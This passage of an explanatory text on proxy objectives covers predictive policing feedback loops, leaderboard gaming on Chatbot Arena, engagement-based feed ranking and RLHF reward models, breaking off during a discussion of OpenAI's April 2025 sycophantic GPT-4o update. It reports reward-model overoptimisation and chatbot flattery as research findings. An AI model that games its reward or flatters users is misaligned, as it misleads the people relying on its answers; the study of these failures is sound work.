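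The bank could detect its own influence from its records. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that three successive predictions are enough in the linear case. The bank's predictions rose by 5 points from year 2 to year 3 and by 2.5 points from year 3 to year 4, so b = 2.5/5 = 0.5. Subtracting half of the first prediction from the second gives 15 − 5 = 10, the percentage who would default without the model's influence. This calculation fails if the economy also changed in those years, as it probably did.

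A developer who understands the effect might also exploit it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means predicting the current world better, from *steering*, which means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how steering can benefit the developer. Without predictions, 70 per cent of one class would pass an exam and 30 per cent of another. Publishing a prediction moves each class's pass rate by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50 per cent.

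The stable predictions are 75 and 25 per cent, and both come true. But predictions of about 83 and 17 per cent would have a lower average squared error for individual pupils, 0.183 instead of 0.188. Each would differ from the actual pass rate by more than 6 points, but the predictions would also move the pass rates to about 77 and 23 per cent, making each pupil's result less uncertain. A company that optimised only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to discourage the weaker class.

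### Sending police where police have been

A prediction can change which outcomes people record, even if the outcomes themselves stay the same. The policing software PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, but the police discover crime mainly where they patrol.

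*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem using an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day a ball is drawn, the only police officer goes to the matching neighbourhood, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too, which makes a return visit more likely.

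Suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in one neighbourhood and 11 per cent in another. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in their urn model, the second neighbourhood's share of visits will approach 100 per cent. If the two rates are equal, the shares settle at a random level that depends on the initial crime records, so those records can have a permanent effect.

The researchers also ran the model with drug crime figures for two areas of Oakland, California. If police visits had been proportional to estimated drug use, the first area would have received 56.7 per cent of them, but its share rose to 100 per cent. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

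Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in one of two areas, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those in the other. Two areas with equal crime then contribute equal numbers of records. In simulations with PredPol's prediction method, this kept the predictions close to each area's correct share of crime, though they were still noisy.

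Whether the runaway result is a failure depends on the aim. If the aim is to discover the most crime, always sending the officer to the 11 per cent neighbourhood achieves it. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of police to match its share of crime. This aim reflects a judgement about fairness as well as efficiency, since one area's residents would otherwise bear all the police attention for a difference of one percentage point.

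The model also leaves out much of real policing. In it, patrols never deter crime, and discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might not work because reporting varies by area and type of crime. Using synthetic data for Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues found that predictions based only on victims' reports missed hotspots in districts where victims are less likely to report crime.

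The best field evidence is in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). The study randomised the days on which officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a map of target areas from an algorithm rather than from a human analyst. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, not arrests. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas, but there was also more crime there.

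This result is reassuring about the algorithm only in comparison with the analysts. It does not establish that either was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues accept. Two of those researchers had helped to develop the method. Because the maps alternated at random from day to day, the trial also could not show what happens when a police force follows the algorithm alone for years.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Both predictive policing and conventional hot-spots policing, which sends officers to areas with high recorded crime, produced feedback. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions it sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods, contrary to expectations from earlier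 studies of other cities. A police force therefore can't assume that dropping the software would end the feedback, or that the bias will follow the pattern expected from those studies.

### A leaderboard for language models

AI companies also respond to scores. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

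*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best result inflates the score, just as picking the model that does best on a fairness test makes it look fairer than it is. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high on average.

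The site also supplies data that companies can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7 per cent. When the researchers increased the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Some of that gain may be useful to real users, since real users wrote the requests. The experiment did not measure how much any company actually gained from the data.

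Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They had complained to the organisers in November 2024 that the site showed Cohere's model too rarely. The following month the organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued.

After the paper appeared, the platform rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that a provider who submits more models for testing does not wrong one who submits fewer. That is a fair answer to the complaint about unequal submissions, as long as every provider knows it can submit several models. But it does not address selective publication, which would distort the scores even if every provider did it. Singh and colleagues want the platform to publish every result permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three private versions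 at a time. Scoring the released version only on new votes would also remove the benefit of a lucky test.

### Adopting the score as a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their decisions. A company that games a leaderboard can still know that its model is no better, but Nguyen is concerned with people who lose sight of the difference between a better score and a real improvement. For example, a student might go to university to understand history and, by the third year, choose courses only to raise their average mark.

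Value capture makes a bad proxy harder to correct. A teacher who drills pupils for a test because her job depends on it can still tell the school board what the test misses. If she has come to believe that good teaching means high value-added scores, she will see nothing to report. She may also be content, so asking whether she is satisfied would not reveal the problem.

Simple metrics are useful, though, because strangers can share them. An employer can compare graduates of two universities by their marks without knowing any of their lecturers, and a small developer can use a public leaderboard to show that it can compete with famous rivals. A detailed description of each student would capture more, but few employers would read hundreds of them. *Building less-flawed metrics* notes that many desirable properties of a metric are in tension, so a measure that everyone understands may have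 to leave a lot out. The number a person adopts is also not always worse than the value it replaces. Someone who starts to care about a daily step count may become healthier than they were with a vague wish to exercise.

People need to use the same number to coordinate with each other, but they do not have to judge their own lives by it. A teacher can report test scores to the district while keeping her own notes on which pupils have started to read for pleasure, but this takes some determination if only the scores affect her pay.

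## Engagement as the objective of social media feeds

A social media platform scores posts each time someone opens the app and ranks them mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning the clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time it can record. It is much harder to record whether people are glad they saw a post or how the post affected public debate. Critics argue that ranking by engagement harms both users' satisfaction and public debate.

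### From predictions to a ranking

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review from 2025, describes the usual steps. The platform removes clearly illegal material, selects some candidate posts, ranks them and inserts advertisements. Advertising pays for the service, so the company wants to keep people entertained. That aim is too vague to settle which post should come next, so the software predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

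score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

This is another weighted sum, so the weights set how many likes are worth one comment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

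Leaked documents reveal some of the weights that Facebook used. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that in late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. The following January, its head of News Feed announced that the company would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri (2018), *Bringing People Closer Together*). The company called the new metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. A like earned one point, and an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, earned five (The Hill, *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*). Comments also earned points.

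According to KVIA, an American broadcaster, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It used the answers to adjust the weights for different relationships, such as close friends and acquaintances.

Suppose a photo of a friend's dog competes with a post attacking cyclists, and the software makes these predictions for every 100 views:

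| | Dog photo | Attack on cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 30 | 6 |
| Emoji reactions | 2 | 4 |
| Comments | 1 | 5 |

Let c be the weight on a comment, whether friendly or hostile. With one point for a like and five for a reaction, the photo earns 40 + c points and the attack earns 26 + 5c. The photo wins by 41 to 31 when c is 1, the same weight as a like. The posts tie when c is 3.5, and the attack wins by 51 to 45 when c is 5 and by 101 to 55 when c is 15.

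The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, had complained about which of its posts did well on Facebook. A list about things that white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its news videos and articles about animals struggled. Peretti blamed Facebook's change to ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so it had a stake in the matter, but Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that also found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Facebook's own researchers suspected a problem by April 2019, according to a news report carried by Canal Meio.

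A publisher's complaint and a count of angry faces gave staff reason to re-examine the weights, although this evidence can't be used to separate the effect of MSI from a general rise in political anger. In 2019 the company considered reducing the weight on reactions but decided against it. An employee explained that the company had chosen, out of caution, not to distinguish between emotions. An angry face therefore counted as much as a heart, though the policy may have seemed neutral.

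In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reaction to one and a half times that of a like. With that change, the attack on cyclists in the example would rank higher only if the comment weight were above 5.25. A Facebook spokesperson said the company had tested several versions of MSI before launch and kept refining the formula, and that its goal was still to encourage interaction between family and friends. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

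### Longer visits that people regret

Replacing the weights would not help much if behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps while hoping nobody refills it. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves crisps, and refills it.

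In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate one. The deliberate self gets an average value of v from each post, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. The time spent on one post would be worth W elsewhere. Once the deliberate self has had enough, the user leaves unless the impulsive self wants the next post, which happens with probability p each time. On average:

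posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts that the user wanted to see, and the second covers the rest. If the expected benefit is negative, the deliberate self stays away from the platform altogether. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the company makes its posts harder to resist:

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Posts per visit | Net benefit to the user |
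|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracked only visit length would see steady progress until its users suddenly quit. If it had instead made its posts interesting for longer, with p at 0 and q at 0.95, a visit would average 20 posts and the benefit would be 20. The company would record almost the same engagement as in the fourth row, where the benefit is 1.

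Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy and that its only mistake is to infer happiness from behaviour, so their argument does not require a greedy company. They also do not treat every temptation as harmful. If v also rose by 0.4 times p, because tempting posts tend to be more enjoyable, the user's benefit would increase from 10 to 11 as p rose to 0.5, then fall as p rose further.

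The model is not based on data, so it cannot show how many visits are driven by impulse and how many by deliberate choice. It also assumes that a user's deliberate preferences are the real ones, which someone who has enjoyed an unplanned hour of comedy clips might reasonably dispute.

### Estimating value from behaviour

Some behaviour is better evidence than other behaviour of what users value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat a post's value to a user as a construct, and estimate the probability that the user values the post given everything the user did. They tested the method on Twitter's notifications, using three days of data on millions of users.

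The method needs an *anchor*, one action whose meaning is fairly certain. The anchor chosen was the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The favourite button was rejected because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

A simplified example shows how to use the anchor to interpret other actions. Suppose people press "See less often" on a tenth of the notifications they do not value. If they press it on 35 out of 1,000 notifications that they clicked, they probably did not value about 350 of them, so a click implies a 65 per cent chance that the person valued the notification. If they press it on 7 out of 1,000 that they replied to, a reply implies a 93 per cent chance.

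I chose those counts to match the real estimates.

The model estimated a 65 per cent chance of value after a click, 77 per cent after watching a video, 84 per cent after following a link and 93 per cent after a reply. It also captured combinations that fixed weights would miss. For example, a long session in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (91 per cent), but weak evidence if the user was already in the app (64 per cent).

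The estimates depend heavily on which actions the researchers assume to be connected. An earlier version ignored the fact that people often open a notification before rejecting it. In that version, a click lowered the estimated chance of value from the starting assumption of 50 per cent to 32 per cent. The researchers found this implausible and added the connection. The change was sensible, but because an implausible result prompted it, the plausibility of the final figures is weaker evidence that they are right. The researchers recommend further checks, such as comparing the estimates with users' survey answers.

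### Asking people about their own feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and asked them to rate tweets from two lists, presented in random order. One list held the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the person, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The second list served as a baseline, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

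| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with its ranking than with the newest tweets first. When asked, however, people preferred the ranking only slightly overall, and on politics they preferred the newest tweets first.

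The researchers then built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards the opposing party stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

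The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which came from Twitter's own ranking. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by political opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X, comparing the values expressed in posts with how much the ranking amplified them. They attribute the mismatch between what the ranking amplified and users' stated values to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately would not remove the mismatch.

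### Experiments that rerank the feed

A survey about single tweets cannot show whether a different feed would change people's attitudes. Researchers outside social media companies can now test this with browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants had flagged posts pushed far down their feeds for a week, while others saw extra flagged posts for a week. Each group had its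 own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

The researchers measured *affective polarisation*, or hostility towards supporters of the other party, by asking participants to rate their warmth towards those supporters from 0 to 100 degrees. Participants who saw about 91 per cent fewer flagged posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be as low as 0.15 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the feed with fewer flagged posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers detected no effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though a larger study might.

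*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on more platforms. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election and randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers.

| Alternative | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
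|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
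| Add News | Added posts from 95 news sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 |

The five together reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

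Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. X's own ranking was therefore probably not on the Pareto frontier between the company's interests and society's, since another ranking served both better. But the changes are tiny, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Most people use social media on their phones, which may have weakened all the effects.

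### Turning the ranking off

These results seem to conflict with a large study from the 2020 US election, in which academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that those users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

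In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved opinions towards conservative positions. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

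Their explanation is that the ranked feed introduces people to accounts they then follow. Of those who switched to it, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not switch. A chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts, so turning the ranking off does not undo its influence. If the same happened on Facebook, the 2020 study could have found no effect even though the ranking had already shaped people's views.

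The asymmetry may also arise because the people who had been using the ranked feed differ from those who had been using the chronological one. Three-quarters of the participants had been on the ranked feed, which is the default, and those on the chronological feed had presumably chosen it.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction, which agrees with the 2020 study. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps any hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi's team targeted the hostile posts themselves. Changing what people see can therefore reduce polarisation, even if returning to chronological order does not.

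All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so politicians and journalists kept writing for the old ranking. They might write differently if a platform changed its objective for everybody. Experiments on individual users cannot measure that response, so the full effect could be larger than any of these studies suggests.

### What could replace engagement

Platforms could ask people what they want to see and train a model to predict the answers. The Twitter audit suggests that this would reduce anger, but also that people may ask for fewer posts from their opponents. Few users answer surveys or press buttons such as "See less often", so the model would still have to infer most people's preferences from their behaviour.

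*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 4 per cent of Republicans approve of one post, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 26 per cent of Republicans approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, at 32 per cent against 28. A bridging rule that ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' approval rates would place the second post higher, because its lower rate is 26 per cent and the first post's is 4. This is the max-min rule used to choose the balanced tutoring plan.

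If a feed's formula rewards agreement across a divide, somebody has to choose the divide. A rule based on political parties doesn't help with a dispute between landlords and tenants who vote the same way. It can also hide a minority's justified complaint if the majority dislikes it, and writers could learn to please both sides with platitudes. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it, but a formula that rewards agreement may not distinguish between the two.

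A platform could also score posts directly for their expected effect on society. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turns social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective, and Piccardi's eight features follow the same approach. One of the eight is social distrust, which an accurate report of corruption might well express. Requiring four features before demoting a post makes it less likely that such a report would be demoted. Choosing the features is still a political decision, and a company that made it would have considerable influence over public debate.

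Long-term well-being is closer to what most critics want, but it gives a platform little to train on. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, six months of altered feeds had no measurable effect on it. Companies could instead track whether users return, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model people return as long as a visit has any net benefit, so this measure would not register a fall in that benefit from 10 to 1. Surveys of current users can also mislead. If half of them rate their well-being at 8 and half at 4, the average is 6, but it rises to 8 if the second half quit in frustration.

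### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some choice over how a platform ranks posts. Article 27 requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several rankings, it must let users switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one ranking not based on profiling.

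Neither article specifies what a company must optimise. An option without profiling could show the newest posts first, or it could still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone the posts with the most comments. Many people will also keep the company's default setting, as most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had done.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, and the European Commission has used this duty to challenge the design of feeds. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She understands it as a combination of design features, user data and algorithms that together keep people on a service for as long as possible.

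In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken EU law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*, the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. The company could be fined up to 6 per cent of its parent's global turnover.

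The Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram in July. The fine could be up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026). On 6 November the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Evidence about rabbit holes on one platform may not apply to another. Later studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not only through recommendations.

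The two-selves model offers some support for the Commission's approach, since removing infinite scroll gives the deliberate self more chances to stop. It also implies that the benefit depends on the content, because autoplay does less harm when people want the next video. In the earlier example, reducing p from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the user's benefit from 1 to 9. It would also shorten the average visit from 19 posts to 11, leaving the company fewer places for advertisements.

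## Human ratings as the objective of language models

Chatbot developers face much the same problem as social media companies. They want answers that help people, but they can record only how people react. A *language model* is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. This teaches it which words are likely, but not which answers are helpful or honest, so developers usually train it further on human judgements. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

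### From comparisons to a reward

Raters first read a question and two possible answers, and choose the answer they prefer. The developers use thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score, r. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, set out the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

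P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting score for A is about 1.1 points higher than B's, because e^1.1 is about 3, the ratio of 75 to 25. If 75 per cent also prefer B to C, then A's score is about 2.2 points higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 90 per cent would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

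The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a number, so it can score answers that nobody has rated. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers generally subtract a KL penalty from the score when the chatbot moves away from the original model.

A high score from the reward model can be misleading because the model can mispredict which answer raters would prefer, and because raters can prefer an answer that is bad for them.

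### Overoptimising the reward model

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the reward model's misjudgements in an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for a smaller model's score and found that its gold score rose at first and later fell.

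The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows the formula

gold score = d(g − hd)

where g and h depend on the size of the reward model and on its training data. With invented values of 1 for g and 0.25 for h, the formula gives:

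| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance from the original model (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the score followed a similar curve, d(g − h ln d).

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the language model's gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

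The experiment's main limitation is that its gold judge is itself a reward model. The experiment therefore measures how badly one reward model copies another. Both kinds were built on GPT-3 and may share errors that people would not make. If they do, the real problem is worse than the experiment suggests. The gold judge's scoring also stayed fixed, whereas people change their minds. And because the gold score was correct by definition, the experiment could not detect answers that please raters but harm them.

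Later studies found similar patterns but also used models as judges. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods when GPT-4 is the judge. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

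*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which uses a gold judge with 70 billion parameters, reports that performance grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The amount of useful optimisation therefore depends only very weakly on the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which would let developers move the model about twice as far before the gains stop and would raise the best performance by about 40 per cent.

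### What one reward hides when raters disagree

A single score assumes that some answers are simply better than others. Suppose raters compare two answers, X and Y, which they value as follows:

| | 60% of raters | 40% of raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 |

If everyone chooses the answer they value more, X wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. Its reward is therefore 0.41 points higher, and a chatbot that maximises the reward will give X to everybody. Y would be almost as good for the majority and far better for the minority, but the comparisons don't record how strongly each rater prefers an answer.

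Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school pupils apply to university. Its developers ask customers whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some poorer pupils never find out how they could afford to go.

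Siththaranjan and colleagues call the family's income *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins when it faces every other answer equally often.

The Borda count of an answer depends on its competitors. Suppose raters also see an answer Z, which the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between Y and X:

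| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Here the change is an improvement on average. But X still beats each of the other answers head to head, and many voting theorists think such an option should win. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count that RLHF inherits.

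Raters can also influence the result by lying. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count would fall to 40 per cent and X would win. Paid raters may not care enough to do this, but an organised group of users might.

If raters' disagreement is just random variation that affects every answer in the same way, the reward ranks answers by their average value. In general, though, no method can guarantee that ranking from comparisons alone, because different sets of values can produce identical choices.

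Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value a training method can lose. They divide the highest average value that any permitted model could achieve by the average value of the trained model. The method's *distortion* is this ratio for the worst possible population of raters. In the first example above, the ratio is 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6.

Their raters are less consistent than the ones in that example. A rater who values two answers at u and v, on a scale from 0 to 1, chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u − v))). When β is 5, raters choose an answer they value at 1 over an answer they value at 0 about 99 per cent of the time, but they choose an answer they value only 0.1 more than the other 62 per cent of the time. This inconsistency is useful because it makes strong preferences produce more lopsided results than weak ones.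 With β at 5, Y would win 62 per cent of its comparisons with X. X would win most of them only if β were above about 16.

If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model, rather than giving each answer a score. RLHF's distortion can be at least β for large β when nothing limits how far the model can move, and it can grow exponentially with β when a KL limit applies.

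The exponential result comes from an example with three answers. Nearly all the comparisons involve answer C, which the original model hardly ever gives. The reward model therefore learns how A and B each do against C, but very little about how they compare with each other. A tiny group that loves B can push its score above A's, although almost everyone else gets more from A. The KL limit stops the language model from switching to C, so it ends up giving B.

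These are worst cases, so they do not show how much value real chatbots lose. Nash learning also does not solve the original problem. If raters always choose the answer they value more, X beats Y by 60 to 40, and Nash learning selects X too.

Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same formula, so its top model could in theory be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and in their analysis the outcome can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

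### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Even a reward that predicted every rater's choice would be a poor objective if raters chose flattery. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the update was sycophantic.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals and chooses how much weight to give each. The update discussed in the post added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

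Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan:

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Primary only | 70:30 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6.9 |

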